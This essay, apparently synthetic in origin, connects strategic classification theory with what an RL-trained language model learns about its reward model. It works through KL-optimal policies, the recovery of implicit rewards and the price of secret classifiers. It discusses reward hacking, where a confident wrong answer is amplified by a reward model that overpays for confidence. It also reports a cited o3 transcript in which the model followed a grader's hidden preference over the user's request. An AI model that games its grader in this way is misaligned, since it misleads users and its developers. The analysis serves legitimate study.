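# What a policy knows about its reward model when it sees only sampled rewards

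## How a scored agent can learn about its scorer

Strategic classification studies classifiers whose subjects change their features, at some effort or expense, to get a better decision. In the usual example, a bank applies a rule to a few facts about a loan applicant, such as her credit history and the number of cards she holds, to approve or refuse the loan. She wants the loan whether or not she can repay it, so she may open another credit card, which can raise her score but has nothing to do with her chances of repaying. Whether she does this depends on what she thinks the rule is.

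A language model in reinforcement learning is in a similar position. An automatic process scores its outputs, and training pushes it towards outputs that score well, including some that do so for bad reasons. But the model usually doesn't see the rule behind the scores, and researchers disagree about what, if anything, it learns about that rule. Most of the theory starts with an applicant who knows everything, so this section does too.

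### The applicant who knows the rule

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, described a game with two moves. The bank moves first and publishes a classifier f, which gives every possible set of features either +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). The applicant has true features x and decides which features u to present. Changing x into u costs her c(x, u). She chooses

Δ(x) = argmax over u of [ f(u) − c(x, u) ],

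the features that leave her best off once she has paid for the change. This is her best response to f. Going from refusal to approval takes f from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so she moves only if she can reach some approved set of features for less than 2, and then she takes the cheapest. Otherwise she stays as she is.

The bank wants to be right about the applicant as she was before she changed anything. Her true label h(x) is +1 if she would repay and −1 if not. The bank picks the f that minimizes the probability that f(Δ(x)) ≠ h(x), expecting every applicant to respond as just described.

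A made-up example shows the effect of that expectation. Suppose a credit score is the only feature, everyone above 600 repays and nobody else does, and every 20 extra points cost an applicant 1, so that a climb of less than 40 points is worth making. If the bank approves at 600, everyone above 560 gets a loan, including many who will default. If it approves at 640, only people above 600 find the climb worthwhile and the bank makes no mistakes, but good applicants between 600 and 640 have to raise their scores when they should not have needed to.

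The applicant can do this calculation only because she knows f. Hardt and colleagues deliberately assumed that she does, partly because they expected secret rules to leak. Real applicants know less. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which keeps its exact formula secret, though the public knows in general terms how it calculates scores.

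### How a language model gets its score

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model in training the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of training from rewards, describes a scheme that most methods share. In its usual form it runs like this:

1. The training program gives the policy a prompt and samples one response from it, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).
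2. A grader scores the response. The grader may be a test suite, a person or another language model. Often it is a reward model, a learned network that gives each response a single number and that developers typically train on pairs of responses of which people preferred one.
3. An optimiser, the part of the program that changes the network's weights, uses the number to make that response more or less likely in future.

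The program then moves on to another prompt and does the same again, many thousands of times.

For the third step, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study the most basic rule:

new weights = old weights + η · r · ∇ log p(y | x).

Here x is the prompt, y the sampled response, p(y | x) the probability that the policy gave it, η the step size and r the score. The gradient term, ∇ log p(y | x), is the direction in which to change the weights to make y more probable. In their setting r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other, so only correct responses change the weights. Practical systems often compare responses with each other first. GRPO, a widely used method, samples several responses to the same prompt and measures each against the group's average. The update rule in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) instead takes the probability that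 the reward model would prefer one response to another and subtracts one half, so a response becomes more probable if it is likely to be preferred and less probable if it isn't.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the optimiser uses the score as a multiplier when it updates the policy's weights. The score arrives after the response is complete and is never an input to the network. Unlike a loan applicant who reads the bank's letter, the policy is affected by its score only through a slight change in its weights.

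There are exceptions, and they matter for what follows. A developer can paste the score of an earlier attempt into the next prompt, and then the network reads it as it reads any other text. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that models can adapt in this way, through context and feedback, while their weights stay fixed, which people often call in-context reinforcement learning. Information about the grader can also turn up in the prompt or the working files. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reproduce a transcript from a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 in which the user asked for an odd number while a block of metadata revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user and went with the grader. (They say that they cherry-picked their transcripts,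 so the example shows that this can happen and says little about how often.)

### One lever at a time

Even the optimiser gets rather little information from each score, because the score covers only the action taken and not the alternatives. This is called bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits", where a gambler finds out only what the chosen machine pays. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, provides more information because the text includes the right answer at every step.

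Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu treat training on final scores as a bandit problem of this kind, in which the prompt determines which row of machines the gambler faces and each possible response is a lever. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, there are about 10^470 levers, and a training run will try only a tiny fraction of them.

All of a policy's responses come from the same weights, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probability of similar ones. Picturing the responses as separate slot machines is misleading in this respect. If a blunt answer to a geography question scores well, blunt answers to history questions may become a little more likely too. A policy can therefore learn a general habit from a few scored responses, even if most of the responses that later show the habit were never scored.

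### What an agent may have to go on

Between the applicant who has read the rule and the gambler with one payout there are several intermediate positions.

| What the agent has | What this gives it | Who is typically there |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of its own attempts | One number per attempt, nothing on the alternatives | A language model in ordinary reinforcement learning; an applicant who tries again after a refusal |
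| Scored examples of others | Decisions on cases it did not choose | An applicant who compares notes with friends |
| A prior over scorers | A sense of which rules are likely before any score arrives | An applicant who has heard how lenders usually decide; a language model after pretraining |
| A description in words | Some of the features that count, or do not | Clients of a lender that rules out certain factors; a model whose prompt or training documents describe the grader |
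| Visible tests or grader code | The exact rule for the cases that the code covers | A coding agent with the test file in its working directory |
| The scorer's gradient | For any output, the small change that would raise the score | An image generator that its developers train by differentiating through a reward model |
| The scorer's full weights | The score of any output it cares to try, and the gradient as well | The applicant in the standard model; anyone who downloads an open reward model |

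*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the case where the applicant sees other applicants' features and the bank's decisions on them, fits her own classifier to these examples, and responds to that classifier. In Germany, a data-donation project tried this on a larger scale, collecting samples from the public to reverse-engineer the credit bureau SCHUFA's secret algorithm. Compared with bandit feedback, scored examples tell the applicant more about people quite unlike her, but she cannot choose which cases to ask about.

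In Cohen and colleagues' model of priors and descriptions, agents share a probability distribution over the classifiers that the bank might be using. The bank can narrow this distribution by telling them something true but incomplete. For example, a lender might reveal that it does not consider collateral, or a technology firm might tell candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees.

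A language model's prior about its scorer comes from pretraining, which likely included a good deal of text about tests, marking schemes and reward models. Sharing a starting point with the reward model may also contribute to the prior. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the policy and the reward model both start from the same 9-billion-parameter language model, so they initially represent text in much the same way. This doesn't give the policy access to the reward model's later weights, but it makes it less surprising if both are sensitive to the same features of a response.

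Text generators have access to their reward model's gradient less often than image generators do. Wu's survey mentions ImageReward, a reward model for images that its developers used to tune an image generator directly. The gradient shows whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise the score. Text training mostly relies on sampling and scoring because a word cannot be changed by a slight amount.

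An agent can fit several rows. An ordinary policy has its own scores and its prior, and on coding tasks it sometimes has the tests as well. The standard model puts the applicant in the last row. The four views described below disagree about how much that difference matters.

### A reward model that overpays for confidence

Suppose a reward model gives extra points for a confident tone, so that "The capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila" scores higher than "I think the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila". The wrong answer "The capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" also scores higher than the hedged correct one. This confident wrong answer is an exploit, a response that scores high without doing what the designer wanted. A policy that produces exploits is reward hacking.

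*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists overconfidence among the documented biases of real reward models, along with biases toward length, agreement with the user and even redundant whitespace. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests this directly. A sound reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. Every reward model tested scored the plain wrong answer higher than the hedged wrong one, and accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged.

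In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave an open reward model the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with a marker of certainty 0.82, and openings with a hedge −1.86. This early, small model thus scored plain statements above both hedged and emphatic ones, and adding a marker of certainty to a plain statement would have lowered its score by about 3.2 points. In the running example, therefore, a "confident" answer is one without a hedge.

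In one experiment, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a handwritten reward that adds points for eleven words and phrases, such as "certainly", "definitely" and "no doubt". Each distinct marker is worth 1/11 of a point, up to a ceiling of 0.5, and repeating one earns nothing. Someone who reads the formula can see that six different markers reach the ceiling and a seventh adds nothing, but a policy that receives only total scores would have to discover this by trial and error.

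### Three things "know" can mean

A policy trained for long enough against the reward model of the running example will probably hedge less. Whether it then knows that the reward model favours confidence depends on which of three claims we mean.

In the weakest sense, a policy knows about its reward model if its weights contain information about the reward model. Training changes the weights in a way that depends on the reward model, so a researcher might be able to work out what it scored highly by comparing the network before and after training or by studying its internal activations. The policy may still not use this information when it writes.

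A policy's behaviour can also fit its scorer, in that its responses get high scores, just as a key filed by trial and error fits a lock. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model can reliably earn high reward in this way without any internal representation of reward.

The most demanding claim is that the policy has a belief about the grader that it can apply in a new situation. Suppose the developers switch to a reward model that rewards hedging, and the policy learns of the change from a document before it receives any new scores. A policy that has only adapted to past scores will keep sounding confident until new scores change its behaviour, whereas one that acts on a belief about the grader will start hedging at once. Højmark and colleagues use a similar test for what they call reward-seeking, the degree to which behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. They finetune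 two copies of a model on documents that describe opposite grader preferences, then measure how much the copies' behaviour diverges. Some intervention of this sort is necessary, because a policy that pursues its developers' goals and one that follows the grader's preferences behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

A policy can also have a roughly correct belief about graders and still fit its reward model poorly. For example, it might believe that graders like confidence and so add "certainly" to its answers. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues examined would have given those answers lower scores.

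### Four views

Some writers apply the standard model directly and treat the policy as if it knew the reward model's weights, on the grounds that enough training against a score brings a policy close to the best response to the rule behind it. On a view closer to Ghalme and colleagues, the policy responds to an estimate of the scorer based on limited evidence, and its mistakes about the scorer cause mistakes in its behavior. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward only makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, so a policy can stop hedging without representing a grader or aiming at a score. On the view that Højmark and colleagues' work supports, the policy starts with expectations about graders from pretraining, revises them during reinforcement learning, and may stop hedging on a given task because it expects the grader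 there to penalize hedging.

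## The view that a policy can be treated as knowing its reward model

A bank that keeps its decision rule secret still has to guess how much of it applicants will learn. Hardt and colleagues thought the bank should plan for applicants who learn all of it. They noted that rules can leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. They added that openness is desirable in matters of public interest and that regulators sometimes demand it. They allowed that their analysis might show secrecy to be necessary in some cases.

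They tested the idea on 7,076 user tips, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviewing places. Their simulated spammers could add words to a message at little cost but lost revenue if they removed a link. A classifier designed for such spammers beat a standard one even when there was little gaming, and even when the researchers had misjudged the spammers' costs. Every simulated spammer knew the classifier exactly, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when spammers have to guess the rule, the case that Ghalme and colleagues took up.

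The argument also applies to language models, with a slight change. The optimiser adjusts the policy using a very large number of scored outcomes, and the policy never works out a best response itself. If training goes on long enough, the policy should reach the behaviour that an agent with full access to the reward model would have chosen directly. For the most common training objective, that end point has an exact formula.

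### The best response in training

Developers rarely want the highest score at any price. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a policy that maximises expected reward and nothing else puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, and that this would happen even with a perfect reward model. To prevent it, developers charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They usually measure the distance by the KL divergence, which expresses how far two probability distributions differ:

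KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y) · log[ p(y) / p₀(y) ].

The sum runs over every possible response y to a given prompt, p₀(y) is the response's old probability, and p(y) is its new one. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training then aims to maximise

J(p) = Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀),

where r(y) is the reward and β sets the price of moving. The loan applicant's problem has the same form: a benefit minus the cost of leaving the place where she started. Here, though, the developer sets the cost.

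The policy that maximises J follows in three steps, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out in full.

1. Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), both terms fit under one sum: J = β · Σ p(y) · log[ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / p(y) ].
2. Let Z be the sum of p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and let p\*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
3. Substituting p\* into the first step gives J = β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p\*).

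The first term in the last line is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when p equals p\*. So the best policy is p\*, which we get by multiplying each response's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the old policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The formula is the same whatever the source of the reward, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it both to rewards learned from human preferences and to automatic checks of correctness.

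### A worked example

Take the reward model that overpays for a confident tone, and suppose that the policy has only three possible responses to a question about the capital of Vanuatu. It can give the right answer with a hedge, give a wrong answer with a hedge, or state the wrong answer flatly. The third response is the exploit, and the old policy hardly ever gives it. (The example leaves out the flat correct answer to keep the arithmetic short.) With β = 0.25, the formula gives:

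| Response | Old probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Old probability × exp(r/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it's Port Vila" | 0.7000 | 1 | 54.6 | 38.22 | 69.8% |
| "I think it's Luganville" | 0.2999 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.5% |
| "The capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" | 0.0001 | 3 | 162,755 | 16.28 | 29.7% |

The exploit rises from one response in 10,000 to almost one in three. If the reward model had given it 0 instead of 3, the hedged correct answer would have ended at 99.2% and the exploit would have almost vanished. Two reward models that agree on every response the old policy normally gives can therefore have very different best policies, because they disagree about a response that a training run may never have sampled. The best policy "knows" its reward model in the sense that it depends on every score, including the scores of responses that were never sampled.

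The result also depends on β. At β = 1 the exploit's final probability would be below 0.1%, and at β = 0.1 it would be close to 1. Even a fully informed policy is still penalized for moving away from its initial distribution, so it adopts an exploit only if the reward is large enough to offset the response's low initial probability.

### Reading the rewards back

Taking logarithms of the formula for p\* gives

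log[ p\*(y) / p₀(y) ] = r(y)/β − log Z.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rearranges this formula to express the reward in terms of the two policies. Z is the same for all responses to one prompt, so anyone who can compare a response's new probability with its old one can recover its reward, up to a constant. In the example, β times the log ratio is about −0.001 for the hedged correct answer, −1.001 for the hedged wrong one and 1.999 for the exploit. The exploit therefore scores 2 more than the hedged correct answer and 3 more than the hedged wrong one, which matches the rewards in the table. Z changes from prompt to prompt, so this method cannot show whether an answer about Vanuatu scored higher than an answer about Peru.

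A fully trained policy therefore knows its rewards in the weakest of the three senses given earlier, since a researcher could extract them. But the researcher needs both policies to do this, and the trained policy has only its own weights when it writes a response.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives some evidence of how well this works in practice. DPO trains a policy without a separate reward model. It uses pairs of responses of which people preferred one, and adjusts the policy until β · log(new/old) is higher for the preferred response. That quantity then serves as an implicit reward model, which can be compared with an explicit one trained on the same pairs. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared them using models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, measuring how often each picked the preferred response. On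 new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at worst.

The difference also affected training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward model to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO. The resulting policy's win rate against GPT-4 on an instruction-following test was 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

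Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced much of the problem to wording. They trained both kinds of model to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed, using four handwritten replies of each sort. Both kinds learned these perfectly. On paraphrased replies, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones got about 2% right, far worse than guessing. According to their analysis, an update that makes one word more likely at some point in a reply takes probability away from the other words that could have appeared there, including words that mean the same. A policy that has learned to write "The capital is Port Vila" may thus have become less likely to write "Port Vila is the capital", and someone reading rewards from the log ratios would wrongly conclude that the reward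 model gave the second a low score.

Razin and colleagues found a smaller gap on ordinary chat data, where implicit models reached 64.6% accuracy and explicit ones 75.2%. When they tested the same models on mathematics and code, the implicit ones did better, at 72.0% against 62.1%. So rewards read back from a policy sometimes generalise better, and the researchers leave open why.

In another of their experiments, a small model stored a reward but could not act on it. They trained the model to prefer routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start over routes that don't. Used as a reward model, it ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but used as a policy, it produced no correct routes. The formula for p\* allows this, because a response can become thousands of times more likely and still be too rare to appear.

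In all these experiments the policy learned from pairs of responses that the researchers supplied, which give more information than scores on its own samples. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case at issue. The researchers took policies already trained with reinforcement learning and sampled responses from each policy before and after that training. They then trained a new network to pick out the one "after" response from a group of "before" responses. If the formula for p\* holds, the network's scores should approximate the original rewards. The correlation was at least 0.89 in every configuration, and policies trained on the rebuilt reward won 48% to 52% of their comparisons with the original policies.

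That is good evidence that reinforcement learning leaves recoverable information about the reward model in the policy. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many different reward functions can produce the same policy, and say that their method needs only one that explains the change in behaviour. Their network also learned only from responses that one of the two policies had given, so a high correlation is weak evidence about the scores of exploits that neither policy had produced.

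### What a finite run reaches

The formula for p\* describes where unlimited training would end, but doesn't predict where a run of a particular length will stop. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and note that the network may be unable to represent the target with any setting of its weights. They also mention that in earlier experiments, expected reward rose during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, which the Bayesian reading doesn't yet explain. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian result holds as training converges, and that in practice a KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping once the policy has moved a set distance, so developers who stop early in this way have no reason to expect the policy to match p\*.

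In the Vanuatu example, the old policy gives the exploit about once in 10,000 samples, so a run that samples the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the exploit never comes up, the policy will move towards 99.2% hedged correct answers and 0.8% hedged wrong ones. This policy scores 0.913 on the training objective J, close to the true optimum's 1.001, but it never bluffs, whereas the optimum bluffs in almost a third of its answers. A developer watching the training curve flatten could reasonably think that the run had finished.

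Defenders of the full-knowledge view can reply that longer runs and better exploration close this gap. Any response with some probability will come up eventually. Once the exploit has scored 3, the update makes it more likely, so it comes up again sooner. The policy also doesn't need to find it on this question, because a habit learned on one question can spread to others. A run that samples 10,000 similar questions once each should produce about one such answer. This reply repeats Hardt and colleagues' point about learning from outcomes, and it seems right for an exploit as common as this one.

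This view is much less convincing for rarer exploits. To end up as common as the hedged correct answer, the exploit needs a reward of about 3.2 if its old probability is one in 10,000, and about 5.5 if it is one in 100 million. The rarer exploit needs only 2.3 points more, which a learned reward model with no fixed ceiling might well give to some strange response, but a run would have to draw 10,000 times as many samples to find it. The reward an exploit needs grows with the logarithm of its rarity, while the number of samples needed to find it grows in proportion to its rarity. The best policy can therefore consist largely of responses that no practical run would sample.

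A grader with a maximum score narrows the gap a good deal. If a test suite gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then at β = 0.25 training can raise the probability of one response relative to another by at most a factor of 55. Even with unlimited training, the probability of an exploit that passes the tests rises only from 0.01% to 0.014%. The maximum score matters less when β is smaller, because the penalty is weaker.

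A designer could still adopt the full-knowledge view as a precaution and prepare for the best policy even if a run is unlikely to reach it. Hardt and colleagues' bank can do this because it knows its own rule and the applicants' costs, so it can work out how they will respond, although for some cost functions even a nearly optimal rule is too hard to compute. A developer has the reward model's weights and can score any response she thinks of, but to calculate p\* she would have to sum over every possible response. In practice, she can prepare only for the exploits she has already found.

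## The view that the agent forms an estimate of a hidden classifier

The full-knowledge view assumes that an agent ends up responding to the scorer's actual rule. Since 2021, several groups have studied agents who respond to a mistaken version of it. When a bank scores loan applicants, for example, the applicants still weigh the loan against the cost of changing their features, but they have to infer the rule from other people's results, from general expectations or from what the bank did last year. In many of these models, keeping the rule secret hurts the bank, because small errors by the applicants lead to large errors by the bank. In some, secrecy helps the bank.

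### An estimate fitted to examples

In the model of Ghalme and colleagues, the bank chooses its rule f as if every applicant would know it, then keeps it private. Each applicant fits her estimate, f̂, to the bank's decisions on m people drawn at random from the population. She best-responds to f̂, still making only changes that cost less than 2, and the bank judges her new features by f.

Let err(f, g) be the share of the population that the bank misjudges if it decides by f while applicants respond to g. The price of opacity is

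err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

the bank's error when applicants must estimate the rule minus its error when they know it. If the price is positive, the bank would do better to publish f.

The price depends on the people whose outcome changes with the rule they respond to. Ghalme and colleagues call them the enlargement set:

E = { x : f(Δ_f(x)) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x)) },

where Δ_f(x) is the best response to f, as before, and Δ_f̂(x) is the best response to the estimate. Secrecy always hurts the people in this set. An applicant who gets the loan by guesswork either had good enough features from the start or reached some that she could afford, and she could have done the same if she had known the rule. So everyone in E would get the loan under an open rule and misses it under a secret one.

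For the bank, that is a loss if the applicant would have repaid and a gain if she would have defaulted. Let a be the share of the population who are in E and would repay, and b the share who are in E and would default. The price of opacity is then a − b, and the whole of E has the share a + b. An open bank would have lent to everyone in the b group by mistake, so b cannot be larger than err(f, f). Therefore

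price = (a + b) − 2b ≥ P(E) − 2 · err(f, f),

and the price must be positive if P(E) is more than twice the open bank's error. Ghalme and colleagues write this condition as P(E) > 2 · err(f\*, f\*) + 2ε₁, where f\* is the best open rule and ε₁ is the additional error that the bank makes because it learned f from limited data.

### Missing a threshold by a tenth

An example with one feature shows how large E can be compared with the applicants' mistake. Suppose x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and applicants repay if their initial x is at least 0. Raising x by some amount costs that amount, and applicants will raise it by up to 2. The bank approves anyone whose x is then at least 2. If it publishes this threshold, everyone between 0 and 2 raises x to 2, nobody below 0 does, and the bank makes no mistakes.

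Suppose that the applicants estimate the threshold to be 1.9. They are wrong only about people between 1.9 and 2, who make up 0.6% of the population. But everyone between 0 and 1.9 climbs to 1.9, and the bank refuses them. It also refuses the people between 1.9 and 2, who stay where they are because they think they already qualify. E therefore runs from 0 to 2 and holds 47.7% of the population, all of them qualified, so the price of opacity is 0.477.

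An estimate of 2.1 does much less harm. Applicants from 0.1 upwards climb to 2.1 and get their loans, though they go slightly further than necessary. Only the 4.0% of the population between 0 and 0.1 lose out, because they believe the threshold is out of reach.

The difference arises because a best response moves an applicant only as far as the estimated threshold. An applicant who aims at 1.99 fails, just like one who aims at 1. The obvious remedy is to aim a little above the estimate, and Ghalme and colleagues also tested cautious applicants who spend some extra effort in the same direction. In the example, people who guess 1.9 and add a margin of up to 0.2 get past the real threshold, and the price of opacity falls from 47.7% to 0.6%, the share of people who see no need to move.

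### Simulated borrowers

Ghalme and colleagues tested this one-feature case in an experiment. The bank learned its rule from 4,000 labelled people, and each applicant formed her own estimate of the rule from between 4 and 4,096 examples. The price of opacity was about 0.5 with the fewest examples and fell to about 0.3 at around 100. It then stopped falling, even though the applicants' estimates matched the real rule for almost everyone from about 30 examples on.

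The worked case suggests why more examples stopped helping. They bring an applicant's estimate closer to the real threshold, but the estimate may still be too low about half the time, in which case she fails. Half of 47.7% is about 24%, not far below the plateau. In a related experiment with one feature, the price was about 0.35 in roughly half of the runs and zero in the rest. With two features it rose sharply, then declined slowly as the researchers added more, but was still quite large with hundreds.

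The experiments also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending website. Applicants could change six features, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries, and counted as qualified if Prosper graded their risk B or better. When applicants knew the rule, the strategic classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier on applicants who never changed anything (84%). Accuracy was about 9 points lower when applicants had only a few examples, and still about 4 points lower when they had 4,096 each. With 1,024 examples, most applicants moved in the right direction, but many stopped short of the boundary. A safety margin closed the gap only when applicants had about 1,000 examples and used 10% of their total budget for it.

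Some individual cases come from Prosper's social network, where the researchers assumed that people learn from the requests of friends and friends of friends. One borrower would have received a loan with her original features, but nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and lost the loan. Another borrower, just below the threshold, had some approved friends and moved towards the threshold but did not reach it. When each person had only a few examples, a bank that hid its rule refused roughly half of the qualified people whom an open bank would have approved. Much of the harm therefore falls on people with few connections.

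The researchers simulated all of these movements by calculating what a person with a certain estimate would do, and did not observe borrowers doing it. They also measured accuracy against Prosper's predictions, not repayment records. The experiments show that the price of opacity can be substantial on realistic features if applicants respond to their estimates in this way. The theorem alone wouldn't have settled that. If the open bank is wrong about 16% of the time, the theorem's condition requires more than 32% of applicants to be in the enlargement set.

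### Noise and peers

Applicants can also arrive at a wrong estimate without a learning step, as in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021). As Cohen and colleagues summarise the model, each agent sees a randomly shifted version of the classifier and responds optimally to it. In the one-feature case, if half of the applicants saw a threshold of 1.9 and half saw 2.1, the price would be the average of the two earlier results, or about 26%.

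*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022) studies a scoring rule that produces a number instead of a yes or no. Agents see only the features and scores of people in their own group. If nobody in a group has ever had a savings account, its members cannot learn from each other how an account affects a score. The paper examines how such gaps lead to unfair results between groups. Ghalme and colleagues, in concurrent work, point out two differences from their own paper: the designer in Bechavod and colleagues' model knows what each group has learned, and the aim is more to encourage real improvement than to block gaming.

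### A bank that knows how its applicants err

The outcome depends heavily on what the designer knows about the estimates. Suppose the bank in the one-feature case approves from 0, the point at which people start to be good risks. If it publishes this rule, everyone from −2 upwards gets a loan and the bank is wrong about 47.7% of the population. If it keeps the rule secret and applicants put every threshold 0.1 too low, the people below 0 climb to −0.1 at most, the bank refuses them, and it makes no mistakes, so the price of opacity is now −0.477.

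Secrecy helps in this case because the bank has set its bar too low for applicants who know where it is. When the bar is hidden, the applicants who fall short are the ones the bank wanted to refuse. Ghalme and colleagues also found a negative price of opacity in a simulation with two overlapping groups, and it stayed negative as applicants saw more examples.

A bank can't count on this result unless it knows whether its applicants overestimate or underestimate the threshold. If they put it 0.1 too high, everyone from −1.9 to 0 climbs to 0.1 and gets a loan, so secrecy gains the bank almost nothing. Ghalme and colleagues therefore also analyse a bank that knows exactly which estimate applicants will form for any rule. They prove that such a bank can learn a nearly optimal rule from a limited number of examples, much as a bank with informed applicants can. In their main model, the bank loses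 because it prepares for a different response from the one it gets. They leave open how a bank that wants to stay partly secret should choose its rule.

### A shared prior and a partial announcement

A bank could also try to shape applicants' estimates by releasing some information about its classifier. In the model by Cohen and colleagues, applicants share a prior over the possible classifiers, and the bank announces a set H of classifiers that must contain the real one. Applicants rule out everything outside H and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Each applicant then chooses the features that maximise her probability of approval minus the cost of the change. Approval is worth 1, so no applicant will make a change that costs more than 1.

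In the simplest example, two thirds of the population have features x₁ and would repay a loan, and the other third have features x₂ and would not. Changing from x₁ to x₂ costs 2, and changing from x₂ to x₁ costs 3/4. Applicants consider three rules equally likely: h₁ approves only x₁, h₂ approves only x₂, and h₃ approves nobody. The bank uses h₁, which is the correct rule.

- If the bank announces h₁, people with x₂ gain 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 by changing to x₁, so they do. The bank approves everyone and is right about 2/3 of them. It could not do better with another open rule, since h₂ would be wrong about everyone and h₃ would be right about only 1/3.
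- If the bank announces "h₁ or h₂", each has probability 1/2. Somebody with x₂ has a 1/2 chance if she does nothing, and would end up with 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4 if she changed. She stays put, and so do the people with x₁. The bank applies h₁ and is right about everyone.

The partial announcement works because it leaves people in doubt, and silence works just as well here. If all three rules are still possible, changing from x₂ to x₁ would yield 1/3 − 3/4, which is also negative. So the example supports secrecy over openness but doesn't show that a partial announcement is better than silence.

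Another example from Cohen and colleagues does show this. Half of the applicants have a score of 0 and are unqualified, and the other half have a score of 0.4 and are qualified. Raising a score reduces an applicant's payoff by the size of the increase. The bank approves applicants who score at least 0.5. Applicants think the threshold is 0.1 with probability 0.2, 0.5 with probability 0.1, and 0.7 with probability 0.7.

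| The bank announces | Unqualified applicant at 0 | Qualified applicant at 0.4 | Bank is right about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 0.5 | Climbs to 0.5 and gets in | Climbs to 0.5 and gets in | Half |
| Nothing | Climbs to 0.7 and gets in | Climbs to 0.7 and gets in | Half |
| The threshold is 0.1 or 0.5 | Climbs to 0.1 and fails | Climbs to 0.5 and gets in | Everyone |

After the last announcement, the probabilities that the threshold is 0.1 or 0.5 become 2/3 and 1/3. For the applicant at 0, climbing to 0.1 is worth 2/3 − 0.1 ≈ 0.57 and climbing to 0.5 is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so she climbs to 0.1. The applicant at 0.4 has already passed the lower threshold, so staying is worth 2/3 to her, while climbing to 0.5 is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Although the announcement was true, it led the unqualified applicant to aim for 0.1, which doesn't get her in.

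Cohen and colleagues proved that finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary priors, even when people differ only in a single test score. No known method solves every large NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In their proof, people with scores of 0 or more are qualified, but the real threshold is 2/3. The applicants give that threshold probability 1/2 and spread the other half over decoys, which are thresholds so high that nobody near 0 could reach them. The bank can lower the applicants' confidence in the real threshold by including some decoys in the announcement. It makes no mistakes only if that confidence is exactly 2/3, because then everyone above 0 climbs to the threshold and nobody below 0 does. This requires decoys whose probabilities add up to exactly 1/4, which is half of the decoys' total. Choosing numbers from a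 list so that they add up to exactly half of the total is a well-known NP-hard problem.

The applicants' problem can be just as hard. With n possible rules, finding the best response can take on the order of 2ⁿ/√n searches for the easiest way to satisfy a given group of rules, even with two features. For 40 rules, that is more than 100 billion searches. The number is manageable if the rules are linear and there are few features. Still, a theory that predicts behaviour from exact best responses to a prior requires a lot of its agents, far more than Ghalme and colleagues' model does.

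The bank's problem becomes easy if applicants think that every threshold in some range is equally likely. The bank in the first section wanted to lend to people with a credit score above 600, and its applicants would raise their scores by up to 40 points to be certain of a loan. Suppose its threshold is 620, and applicants think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 600 to 648.

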